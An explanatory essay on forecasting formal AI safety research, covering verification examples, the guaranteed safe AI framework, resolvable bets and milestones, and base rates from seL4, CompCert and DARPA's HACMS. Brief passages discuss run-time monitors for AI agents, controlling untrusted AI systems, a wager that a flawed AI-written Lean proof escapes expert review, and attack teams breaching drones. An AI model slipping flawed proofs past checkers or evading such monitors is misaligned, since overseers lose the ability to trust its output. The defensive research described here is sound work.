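# Forecasting formal AI safety research and dividing effort between formal and empirical work

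## What formal safety research tries to produce

Formal AI safety research uses mathematics to support claims about AI systems. A research programme is formal if its main product is a definition, model, theorem or machine-checked proof bearing on AI safety. Part of this work descends from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers describe a system mathematically and prove that it satisfies a stated property in every case the description covers. By 2000 chip designers routinely checked their designs with automated provers, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) recount in *Provably safe systems*. Much other technical work on AI safety is empirical, which means its main product is a measurement or experiment on real AI systems. Researchers do this work by running a model, attacking it or looking inside it.

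A formal guarantee needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. It usually also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier is a procedure that checks a proof, or some other certificate, that the system meets its specification relative to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the world model is, as the example of a water tank shows.

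### A tank that must not overflow

Verification researchers have long used a water tank as a teaching example. *Parametric Systems* (Sofronie-Stokkermans, 2019) gives a version in which a fixed amount of water enters the tank at every time step. A controller reads the level once per step. If the level is above an alarm mark, the controller opens a valve that lets a fixed amount out; otherwise the valve stays shut. Suppose the tank overflows above 100 centimetres, the alarm mark is at 70, the inflow adds 20 centimetres per step and the open valve removes 30.

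The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The world model is a rule for the next level:

- at or below 70, next level = level + 20
- above 70, next level = level + 20 − 30 = level − 10

The proof of the specification assumes that the level is now at most 100 and considers two cases. If the level is at or below 70, the next level is at most 90. If it is between 70 and 100, it falls by 10, so the next level is also at most 90. Every step from a safe level therefore leads to another safe level. A property that every step preserves is called an inductive invariant. A tank that starts at or below 100 stays there forever, and proving this doesn't require simulating infinitely many steps.

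The argument also works without specific numbers. With the valve open, the worst case is a full tank, which overflows only if inflow exceeds outflow. With the valve shut, the worst case is a tank filled exactly to the alarm level, which overflows only if one step's inflow exceeds the gap between the alarm level and the overflow level. Sofronie-Stokkermans derives the two corresponding safety conditions automatically: inflow ≤ outflow, and inflow ≤ overflow level − alarm level. Raising the alarm level to 85 violates the second condition, because a level of 85 leaves the valve shut and the next level is 105.

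The second condition is needed only because the controller reads the water level once per step. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn, 2025) describes the same tank in continuous time, with a valve that opens the instant the water reaches the mark. The level then cannot jump from the mark to the brim between readings, so safety requires only that inflow ≤ outflow. Both calculations are correct, but the tank with its alarm at 85 is provably safe in the continuous model and can overflow in the stepwise one. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) gives a third version that builds the delay into the controller, which may choose any flow up to the remaining room divided by the time until its next decision.

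Pencil and paper are enough for a proof about a tank. People make mistakes in longer proofs, so many researchers write them in a proof assistant, software that uses a small trusted core to check proofs mechanically. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking the proof means checking that the term has the type it claims. Users seldom write the term by hand. They issue commands called tactics, each of which transforms what remains to be proved, until Lean reports that no goals are left (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). The core checks the finished term, so it does not matter how clever or unreliable whoever wrote the tactics was.

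The core does not check whether the definitions match the world. Doll and Shames (2026) warn in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable. This is easy to do with the tank. A modeller might reason that water cannot stand higher than the rim, and so define the next level as 100 whenever the sum exceeds 100. Lean would then accept a proof that the level never exceeds 100 under any controller, including one that never opens the valve.

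Even with sound definitions, the tank proof leaves much unproved. It assumes that every step adds exactly 20 centimetres, so it does not cover a storm that adds 35. It assumes an accurate sensor, although a reading 10 centimetres too low does no harm. If the sensor reads 11 too low, a true level of 81 shows as 70, the valve stays shut and the water reaches 101. The proof also assumes that the valve responds to commands and that the code on the controller's chip follows the rule in the model. The specification rules out only overflow, so it allows the tank to run dry. The tank in *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) may not, because its level must stay between a lower and an upper bound. The specification also allows the outflow to flood the street. Each of these is a gap, a missing link between the proof and safe behaviour in the world.

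Engineers can narrow some gaps while the system runs. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) note that verification gives guarantees only for models, and that any model of physics deviates from reality. They propose a run-time monitor, a program that compares sensor readings with what the model allows and switches to a fallback controller when the two disagree. If the tank stood at 50 with the valve shut, the model predicts 70. A reading of 85 means that the assumption about inflow has failed, and there is still time to close the inlet. A monitor that checked only for overflow would raise the alarm too late, because physical processes cannot be rolled back. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that addresses the gap between model and code by turning a verified model into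 machine code through a chain of proofs.

These methods still require someone to be able to write the model down. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) studied a real water treatment plant in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System* and found it too complicated to model by hand. Instead, they learned probabilistic models from one long log of the plant's operation and kept a second log for testing. They aimed to show that the plant was safe with high probability rather than with certainty.

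### The guaranteed safe AI framework

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for efforts to give AI systems the kind of guarantee that the proof gives for the tank. These approaches combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give an AI system a high-assurance, quantitative guarantee. The world model describes how the system affects the world, and the specification says which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is quantitative because few interesting systems can be shown never to cause harm. Nora Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, describes a typical specification in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, as an upper limit on the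 probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

Each part depends on the ones before it. A specification can mention only things that the world model represents. For example, if the model contains only a tank, the specification can't forbid flooding the street. A certificate, in turn, is only as reliable as the model and specification behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a separate scale, from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. A project can score high on one scale and low on another, as it would with a perfect proof about a poor model.

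The scheme is attractive for powerful AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro point to a complete proof checker for one formal system, MetaMath, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI system could therefore search for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them. For physical systems, the search is often for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the system runs. This shows that the system stays near a safe state, much as a ball in a bowl cannot climb out without a push.

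When proofs are easy to check, the difficulty lies in other steps. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people have to read and judge. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro instead considered generating the code and generating the proof to be the two really hard steps, and left specification to humans with AI assistance. They also claimed that provable safety is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, which is a much stronger claim than the framework needs. Their view of which steps are hardest is plausible for simple requirements, since it is easy to state that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. It is much less plausible for a general specification, meaning one that describes safe behaviour across many tasks and settings, for which researchers have so far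 offered only disputed candidates.

World models raise a similar difficulty. Engineers can train a world model from data when they cannot write one by hand. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) cautions that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors anywhere from the observations to the feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

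### Three kinds of formal programme

Formal programmes differ in what they are waiting for, and a single forecast for all of them would mislead.

Verified software and hardware is the most mature kind of output. People designed the program or chip being verified, and it follows written rules, so the world model is largely given. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Ammann notes that it held up under sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proof effort has historically scaled badly with the size of the system. Vericoding, in which an AI writes both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification, could remove that obstacle. Some researchers want to make the AI system itself verifiable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists distilling learned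 algorithms into verified code, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify.

Guarantees about AI systems acting in the world require everything that verified software requires, plus a model of the environment. The most concrete work is on vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a self-driving vehicle as a loop of control steps and continuous motion, states its safety in a logic designed for systems that combine the two, and adds run-time monitoring. Results for AI agents built on language models are more limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications tends to produce well-formed formulas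 that do not match what the user meant. Run-time monitoring is the only approach in the survey with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. By contrast, safe steps in the tank example add up to a safe run because someone first found an invariant.

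Mathematical theory of alignment is the loosest of the three and covers several research traditions. Agent foundations studies idealised agents, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Learning theory studies when good behaviour in training implies good behaviour on new inputs. Formal work on debate studies when a weak judge can reach the right answer by listening to two stronger AI systems argue. Research on heuristic arguments aims to produce principled estimates of a neural network's behaviour when a full proof is infeasible. Such work can also establish limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), a preprint to treat with caution, claims a fundamental bound on what any fixed verifier can certify. Even if the claim holds, a general bound does not rule out a proof about a particular system.

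Areas of formal safety research progress at different speeds because machines can check only some of the work. For verified software, a machine can check within minutes or hours whether an attempted proof succeeded, so faster search leads fairly directly to progress. For a guarantee about the physical world, people must first measure the world and agree on what counts as harm. In alignment theory, researchers often still have to decide which definition to adopt, and a proof assistant cannot settle that question.

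### What empirical programmes do

Empirical programmes work on existing AI systems. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Red-teamers try to provoke failures, interpretability researchers study the computations inside a network, and others test whether a new training method makes a model safer. None of this requires a complete specification or a world model, so it can start as soon as a model runs.

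The tank with the alarm at 85 shows the characteristic weakness of testing. Tests that start from every multiple of ten between 0 and 100 will never produce an overflow, however long they run, because the water climbs to exactly 100 and then falls back. But from a starting level of 5, it rises to 25, 45, 65, 85 and then 105. Random starting levels would have exposed the fault in about half of all trials, so better tests help a great deal, but Mitsch and Platzer are right that without a model, a test gives no information about untried cases. However, any of these tests would have caught a jammed valve, which the proof assumes won't happen. Formal work also needs such measurements, because someone has to find out how much water actually enters the tank.

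### A forecast and a division of effort

People who fund or do this research have to decide how to divide money and researchers' time between formal and empirical programmes. They first need to forecast how fast each kind of formal programme will progress and whether anyone will find a general specification. A natural starting point is a base rate, which is how often or how fast comparable past efforts succeeded.

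How to divide effort between formal and empirical work depends on the forecast because a guarantee is valuable only if it arrives in time. Suppose a company will hand a treatment plant to an AI controller in five years, and a funder can pay for either a verified model of the plant or a much larger set of tests. If the model takes three years, a proof can cover the controller from its first day. If the model takes ten years, the controller will run for five years with only the tests that somebody else paid for.

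A forecast of fast progress is not always a reason to put more money into formal work, however. If AI tools will soon greatly reduce the cost of producing proofs, a grant for writing them by hand may do more good if it is spent on the specification, or on the measurements that the proof will rely on. Spending also changes how fast the work progresses, so a forecast helps in dividing effort only if forecasters state how much effort they assume.

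## How to write a forecast that can be settled

Nobody can score the prediction that formal methods will make AI safe, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it came true. Forecasters can settle a question if it has a date, a test an outsider could apply, a judge for unclear cases and a rule for what happens if nobody tries. For the treatment plant that will get an AI controller in five years, they could ask whether, on its first day, the controller will have a machine-checked proof that no tank overflows, given a published list of assumptions. The plant's insurer could judge. If the owner never pays for a proof, the question is void, because the outcome reflects the owner's budget rather than the difficulty of the proof.

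The test needs the most care because there are gaps between proof and reality, which the software-testing researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds stresses in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A question about the plant has to specify whether a proof checker or a water gauge settles it.

### The bet over an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) listed fourteen projects in *Provably Safe AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The eighth was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Designers would simulate locks and mechanical methods of picking them, then verify a design against those methods. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lockpicker tested the lock. He called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". A lock is small and has one function,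 but proving it secure requires a model of physical parts and a definition of attack, as does a guarantee about an AI system in the world.

Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, staked $10,000 against $1,000. The other party was apparently Ben Goldhaber. Whoever took the bet wrote as one of that paper's authors, as Goldhaber is, and Omohundro had said that he wasn't into betting. They agreed on these terms:

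- By the end of 2026, someone must have a formally verified design, with a proof that covers mechanical picking, and must have made at least three consistent copies. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- The proof must cover at least a thousand distinct keys, and lockpickers must have the design in advance.
- By the end of 2027, experts must have made credible attempts to pick the lock, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. If they all fail, Goldhaber wins. If one succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
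- If nobody makes a credible attempt on a verified lock, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, each side gives half its stake to a charity they both accept.

Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, because even a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that someone might bend a part a few hours into a challenge so that the key no longer worked, and a spare would let the challenge continue. He wanted a public design because a secret one might be harder to attack without being any better. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, agreed to arbitrate. He expected to defer to a majority vote of his colleagues, since he didn't know the field well.

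The parties never defined "pick". One commenter asked whether it would include a custom device that opens the lock without damage, in a way that would surprise traditional lockpickers. The commenter thought it probably should, unless the device was something like a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that finding a sound definition is a large part of the verification work, so the arbiter should judge whatever definition the proof uses. That is reasonable, since the bettors could hardly do the designers' job in advance, but it means $11,000 depends on a ruling that neither side can predict. The parties could easily have agreed on a few examples, such as that custom tools used at the keyhole count, while drilling and stealing a key do not.

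Omohundro accepted in the same thread that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. A lock could therefore have a correct security proof and still be opened by a tool the proof didn't cover.

### Reading the odds

The stakes indicate what each side had to believe. Let p be the chance that Goldhaber wins and q the chance of a neutral result. If he counts a donation as money lost, his expected gain in dollars is

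10,000p − 500q − 1,000(1 − p − q) = 11,000p + 500q − 1,000

With q at zero, he breaks even when p is 1/11, or about 9%, so he could take the bet while thinking the lock would probably fail. In a later comment he wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%, which is close to the break-even point. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far help from AI alone would get.

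The same calculation for Hatfield-Dodds gives 1,000 − 11,000p − 6,000q. Even if he is certain that no lock will survive, he loses money on average once the chance of a neutral result exceeds one in six, because he loses half of his stake, $5,000, when the result is neutral. People who bet at long odds would do better to return both stakes if the bet is never tested.

By July 2026 the first deadline had not passed, and neither side had recorded a settlement in the thread. If no qualifying lock exists at the end of December, Hatfield-Dodds wins without anyone having tried to pick one. That result would be weak evidence about formal methods. Suppose a funder puts equal trust in an optimist who gave the lock a 15% chance of success and a sceptic who gave it 1%. If no lock appears, the funder's confidence in the optimist should fall only from 50% to 46%, because both expected failure. If a lock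 survived, that confidence should rise to 94%.

The bet also combines two questions, whether anyone will try and whether an attempt would work. One forecaster might give a serious attempt a 20% chance of happening and a 40% chance of succeeding if it does, while another might say 80% and 10%. Both would give the bet an 8% chance, but a funder who pays for an attempt would have a 40% chance of success according to the first and 10% according to the second. Goldhaber lowered his estimate because nobody had started, which is evidence only about whether anyone will try. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss a bet conditional on a registered attempt, and such a bet would have been more useful to funders.

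### A wager on a flawed proof

In 2026 two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed proof by an AI system would get past experts for two days. One of them bets that all of the following will happen within a year of their announcement:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated proof in Lean, and it passes Comparator, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement of the theorem.
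- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat.
- At least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers the flaw, which may be a subtle error in the specification or a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean.

The loser pays the winner's chosen charity. If each side risks the same sum, as the terms suggest, the break-even probability is 50%, so the wager separates opinions that would fall on the same side of the lock bet. A rule for the case where nobody tries is also less necessary here, because many people already use AI to write Lean proofs. Most of the evidence will come from the chat archive.

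The terms don't specify a judge, however, or whether the 48 hours run from the posting or from the experts' first look. A flaw that nobody finds during the year would be the worst outcome for anyone relying on Lean, yet the person who predicted trouble couldn't claim the money. A payout also wouldn't show whether the theorem was badly stated, in which case people have to read definitions more carefully, or Lean had a fault, in which case they have to repair software.

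People can still argue over how to settle a forecast that names a judge, so the forecast should state whether the judge may overrule the written test. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its description required an AI built before the contest it entered, but the market would also settle as "yes" if either man acknowledged success. One trader argued that, under the first rule, a newer model solving the 2024 problems afterwards would not count. Another replied that if the model had never seen those problems, the two men should call their bet settled, "at least in spirit".

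### Scoring the forecasts of 2023 and 2024

Tegmark and Omohundro claimed in September 2023 that it would "soon be technically feasible" to build powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human requirements. They gave no date, but their argument requires the method to work before artificial general intelligence arrives, and they quote median forecasts of 2027 and 2032 for that, depending on the definition. This implies a rough deadline between those years. The claim still can't be scored as written, because a toy demonstration and a product in daily use could both count as technically feasible. Of the two technologies it relies on, automated proof has advanced a great deal, while turning what a large neural network has learned into verified code remains a research goal.

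Some claims in the same paper need less repair. It says that people "may soon routinely use AI to prove program properties" much faster and better than was possible in 2023. "May" makes the sentence impossible to refute, but 2023 is a usable baseline. A forecaster could take a hundred properties that experts had proved by then, with records of the hours spent, and ask whether an AI tool will prove ninety of them in a tenth of the time by a given date. One of the paper's challenge problems is almost ready to use as a forecasting question. Researchers train a neural network to sort lists, and a tool given only the network must recover the sorting algorithm or an equivalent. A forecaster would only need to add a deadline and require a proof that the recovered program sorts every list.

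Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, posted on 9 August 2024, reported that many researchers thought AI theorem proving at the level of human PhDs was "likely about two years away", so the forecast fell due around August 2026. Strictly, it reports other people's opinions, and it doesn't define the level. A starting point comes from a newsletter a month later, *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, which reported the mathematician Terence Tao's judgement that OpenAI's models had risen from an incompetent graduate student to a mediocre one. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) cites the silver-medal performance of DeepMind's AlphaProof at the mathematical olympiad as a sign of Lean's momentum, but this can't count as progress since the forecast, because Omohundro was already pointing to AlphaProof in the comments under the post.

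The forecast looks about right on capability. By 2026 both parties to the Lean wager assumed that AI systems would write proofs worth an expert's time, and they disagreed only about catching bad ones. A judge who asked only for proofs of research-level theorems would probably rule the forecast correct, but one who also required the system to choose a worthwhile problem, as a doctoral student must, might not. Neither ruling would settle much about safety, because proving theorems and verifying software are different tasks. The newsletter's author admitted not knowing the exchange rate between a mathematics student and a software developer, and assumed it was one to one.

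Goldhaber and Omohundro made a better forecast later in the post. They wrote that a software team might spend a year building a system to control an industrial process safely, and that in two years an AI tool "may be able" to generate a verified implementation from a specification in an afternoon. This forecast has a task, a time limit and a human baseline. If they had dropped "may" and named one process and one judge, anyone could now look up the answer. They also sketched a scenario in which a model fine-tuned in 2025 spreads widely and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. The vulnerabilities are still there, but they offered this only as a possibility, so it doesn't count against them. When Omohundro declined to bet, he similarly explained that he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would.

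Sceptics' forecasts can be just as hard to settle. One commenter gave a five-to-ten-year Manhattan project as a "pretty confident lower bound" on the effort needed to achieve the post's aims, even with powerful AI assistance. That forecast states how much effort it assumes, but nobody has funded a project on that scale for provable safety, and only early success could prove the commenter wrong.

### Six milestones

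The table replaces the single large question with six smaller ones. The dates are for checking the results, not predictions, so each forecaster supplies a probability.

| Milestone | Test | Judge | Check at end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verified network component | A mainstream operating system ships, by default, a remote-login server with a machine-checked proof that nobody gets in without valid credentials, given stated cryptographic assumptions | Two proof-assistant experts from outside the project | 2027 |
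| 2. Controller and proof in an afternoon | Given ten unseen specifications for industrial controllers, an AI tool produces code and proof for at least eight, within four hours each and with no human edits | The panel that wrote the specifications | 2028 |
| 3. Physical device under attack | A lock meets the terms of the 2024 bet, and attackers may use any non-destructive tool at the keyhole | The organisers of the picking challenge | 2029 |
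| 4. AI controller at one site | A working plant runs for a year under an AI controller with a certified yearly chance of overflow below 1 in 1,000, and measurements stay within every stated assumption | The plant's safety regulator | 2030 |
| 5. AI agent in one domain | An agent carries out 50,000 real tasks with a certified chance of defined harm below 1 in 10,000 per task, and fewer than ten tasks cause such harm | An outside auditor | 2031 |
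| 6. AI agent across domains | One agent passes test 5 in each of five unrelated domains under a single specification | A panel that includes a known critic | 2033 |

The first milestone has to go beyond current practice. According to *Asking the Right Question*, Amazon's cloud division already verifies Cedar, its authorization language, in Lean, so a forecast that some company will verify some security component would come true at once. Remote login, which usually uses a protocol called SSH, is a harder target and is relevant to AI safety. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) quotes a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems: "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". For this milestone and the second, the judges also need to agree on what counts as a proof. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat, asks first that it compile. He doesn't rule out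 axioms, which are statements that a proof assumes without proving them, but he warns that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Entrants should publish their source code with a complete list of axioms, and the judges should be able to reject any axiom that assumes the hard part.

Milestones four to six need a number in the certificate because a valid bound can be worthless. For example, a certificate that harm has a probability of at most 100% is always correct. In the thread, Omohundro showed how a method that tracks only the range of each input can produce a loose bound. If x is between 0 and 1, the method has to allow for both 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 when it calculates x − x, so it returns a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Another commenter argued that for the large language models in actual use, bounds of this kind would grow until they excluded nothing.

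The limit of ten harmful tasks in the fifth milestone comes from the certified bound. If the bound is 1 in 10,000, an auditor should expect at most five harmful tasks in 50,000. If the bound holds and the tasks are independent, ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time. The company must publish the certificate before the first task, because tests alone can support a bound this loose. With 30,000 tasks and no harm, they would support it at 95% confidence. Supporting a bound of one in a million this way would take three million harmless tasks, which makes a proof correspondingly more valuable. The fourth milestone can't be settled by a count, because a plant with a one in ten risk of overflow each year will still have no overflow in most years. The regulator has to check the assumptions instead.

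Those assumptions offer another way to measure progress. The newsletter quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's suggestion to speak of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and to track how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Judges could compare successive certificates for the same plant by checking whether the new one covers every situation the old one did and at least one more, such as the storm that adds 35 centimetres to the tank in one step. This would be better than counting the assumptions, since an engineer can merge two of them into one sentence.

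For each milestone, forecasters should give the probability that a team will register a serious attempt, say five people working full time for a year, and the probability that the attempt will pass if it is registered. If nobody registers, the second forecast is void. Forecasts for the last two milestones can also be checked for consistency. An agent that passes the sixth test has already passed the fifth, so a forecaster who gives the sixth a higher probability by the same date has made a mistake.

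## How fast formal work moved before AI could write proofs

Forecasters can start from how long similar work took when people wrote the proofs. Software verification has the best records, and they apply directly to milestones such as the verified login server. Statistics on mathematical conjectures apply to alignment theory only where researchers have a precise statement but no proof. Where researchers still lack the definitions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI alignment, provides a record, but it is little more than a single case.

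### The seL4 kernel

A kernel has unrestricted access to a computer's hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always behaves as specified. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and leaves out the assembly and startup code. It also assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

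The team wrote three descriptions of the same kernel. The first is an abstract specification of what each operation does. The second, which they translated automatically from a Haskell prototype, also specifies the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code, which they wrote by hand to make it fast. They then proved that the second description conforms to the first and that the C code conforms to the second. The whole proof is 200,000 lines of script in the proof assistant Isabelle.

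| Activity | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, with design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years |
| Setting up the translation into Isabelle | 3 person-months |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Proof tools, libraries and research on methods | 9 person-years |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |

The proof took about 20 person-years, or about 375 verified lines of C per person-year. Nearly half of that effort went into tools that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel would take six person-years, which would raise the rate to about 1,250 lines per person-year, but they had not measured this on a second kernel.

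Most of the effort went into invariants. The water tank needed one, which was that the level never exceeds 100 centimetres. The kernel needed more than 150, most of them interrelated, and the team had to show that every operation preserves them. The effort a change takes therefore depends more on what it disturbs than on its size. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. When the team added a new kind of single-use access right, they changed less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, to repair the proof. The effort of updating proofs would matter a great deal for an AI controller that its maker updates every month.

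A funder who compares the four months for the specification with the 20 years for the proof might underestimate the work of specification. The team already knew roughly what they wanted, because seL4 belongs to an established family of kernels called L4. Some of the 20 years counted as proof also went into deciding what the kernel should do, because the team kept revising the specification. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed version, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

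### The CompCert compiler

A program proved correct can still misbehave if the compiler mistranslates it into machine instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The theorem is that if CompCert produces output, and the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array, then the output behaves as the source program does. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, as Leroy points out, so users still have to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they need.

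Leroy's small team had been working on CompCert for five years by then. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives its size as 42,000 lines of program and proof, written in three person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018. The totals differ because CompCert kept growing, but they all imply 12,500 to 17,000 lines per person-year.

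The pace for seL4 was similar, at 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, including the tools and libraries. Fisher and colleagues also list smaller verified systems, including a file system, a web browser and a garbage collector, and their figures imply roughly 5,000 to 20,000 lines per person-year. People apparently wrote proofs at a fairly steady speed across very different projects. The number of lines of proof per line of code varied more. It was about 27 for seL4, nine for a small hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine) and 35 for a short cryptographic routine.

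Fisher and colleagues give two reasons why the kernel took so much more work than the compiler. A compiler is correct if its output means the same as its input, whereas a kernel's specification has to describe every operation separately. A compiler also works in stages, so the CompCert team could prove each of its 14 stages correct and then combine the results, but the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. Even the compiler's short theorem relies on long definitions. The CompCert researcher Sandrine Blazy told ETAPS, a European group of software conferences, in an interview that one of the first challenges was to define realistically what a C program means.

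Testing supported CompCert's proof for the parts of the compiler it covered. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs he had found by feeding random programs to C compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that the team had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Every other compiler he tested had errors in its middle stages, but after about six years of processor time he had found no such errors in CompCert's verified middle stages.

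### HACMS and the attack teams

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded a trial on real vehicles partly because seL4 and CompCert already existed. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran for three 18-month phases. One team worked on a hobbyist quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take control of the quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight.

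According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code in special-purpose languages that rule out memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. They delivered this version after 16 months, with most of the original functions. The attackers tried for another six weeks to break into it by radio and failed.

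In the second phase the team ran seL4 on the computer that handles communication and flight plans. They put the security-critical software in one partition and ordinary camera software in another. After a first round of attacks from outside failed, the attackers received full control of the camera's partition for a harder test. They wrecked the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA later repeated the test on the helicopter with two pilots on board, and reports that public hacking attempts at Defcon have failed too.

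The attackers could not touch the vehicles or tamper with the hardware, and jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The attackers also had only six weeks, much less time than a hostile government might spend. Still, Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they had attended design meetings, so the defence did not depend on secrecy.

The researchers rewrote 80,000 lines in 16 months, which looks far faster than seL4, but they proved much weaker properties about most of that code. Facebook's tool Infer can process millions of lines a day, but it proves even less, only that the code has no null-pointer errors or resource leaks. A forecast of how many lines someone will verify is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the property they will prove.

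Of these projects, HACMS is the closest to a guarantee about an AI system in the physical world, although most of its proofs concern memory and messages rather than how a helicopter moves through wind. Its most useful precedent is probably the third-phase geofence, a verified monitor that overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. The owner of a treatment plant could similarly leave the AI controller unverified and prove that a simple monitor can always close the inlet.

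### Unfinished projects and slow decades

All of these rates come from projects that finished, so a forecaster who ignores the unfinished ones will be too confident that a new project will finish. Klein and colleagues trace serious attempts to verify a kernel back to the late 1970s. A team at UCLA completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs in five person-years. Researchers on the Provably Secure Operating System never completed any substantial proof about its code. Two later projects, VFiasco and Robin, produced a precise model of much of C++ but did not verify a substantial part of a kernel. The first completed proof about a kernel's actual code covered 320 lines of an artificial assembly language.

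Kernel and compiler verification each took decades to succeed. About thirty years passed between the first serious attempts to verify kernels and the seL4 proof. Compilers took about forty, counting from the first correctness proof, which Leroy dates to 1967 and which covered only arithmetic expressions. During those decades, a small number of researchers had to invent the tools as well as use them. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. Automation was improving even without modern AI. On the same computer, the best 2011 program for one basic kind of logic problem solved 80 test problems in 40 seconds, while the best 2002 program took about 1,000 seconds.

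Person-years are the better guide for the verified login server, because the tools exist. Suppose its security depends on 20,000 lines of code and its proof is about as hard as seL4's. At 375 to 1,250 lines per person-year, the proof would take 16 to 53 person-years, or about 1.6 to 5.3 years for a team of ten. Without help from AI, the end of 2027 would be a difficult deadline even for a team already at work. The team would also do better to write a new server than to verify an old one, since Fisher and colleagues found that proving things about existing code is harder than developing code and proof together. Nobody has comparable tools for an AI agent that is provably safe across many domains, so the decades of slow progress are a better comparison there.

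### How long conjectures stay open

A mathematical conjecture is already stated precisely when it is published, so the time until someone proves or refutes it shows how long people need when only the proof is missing.

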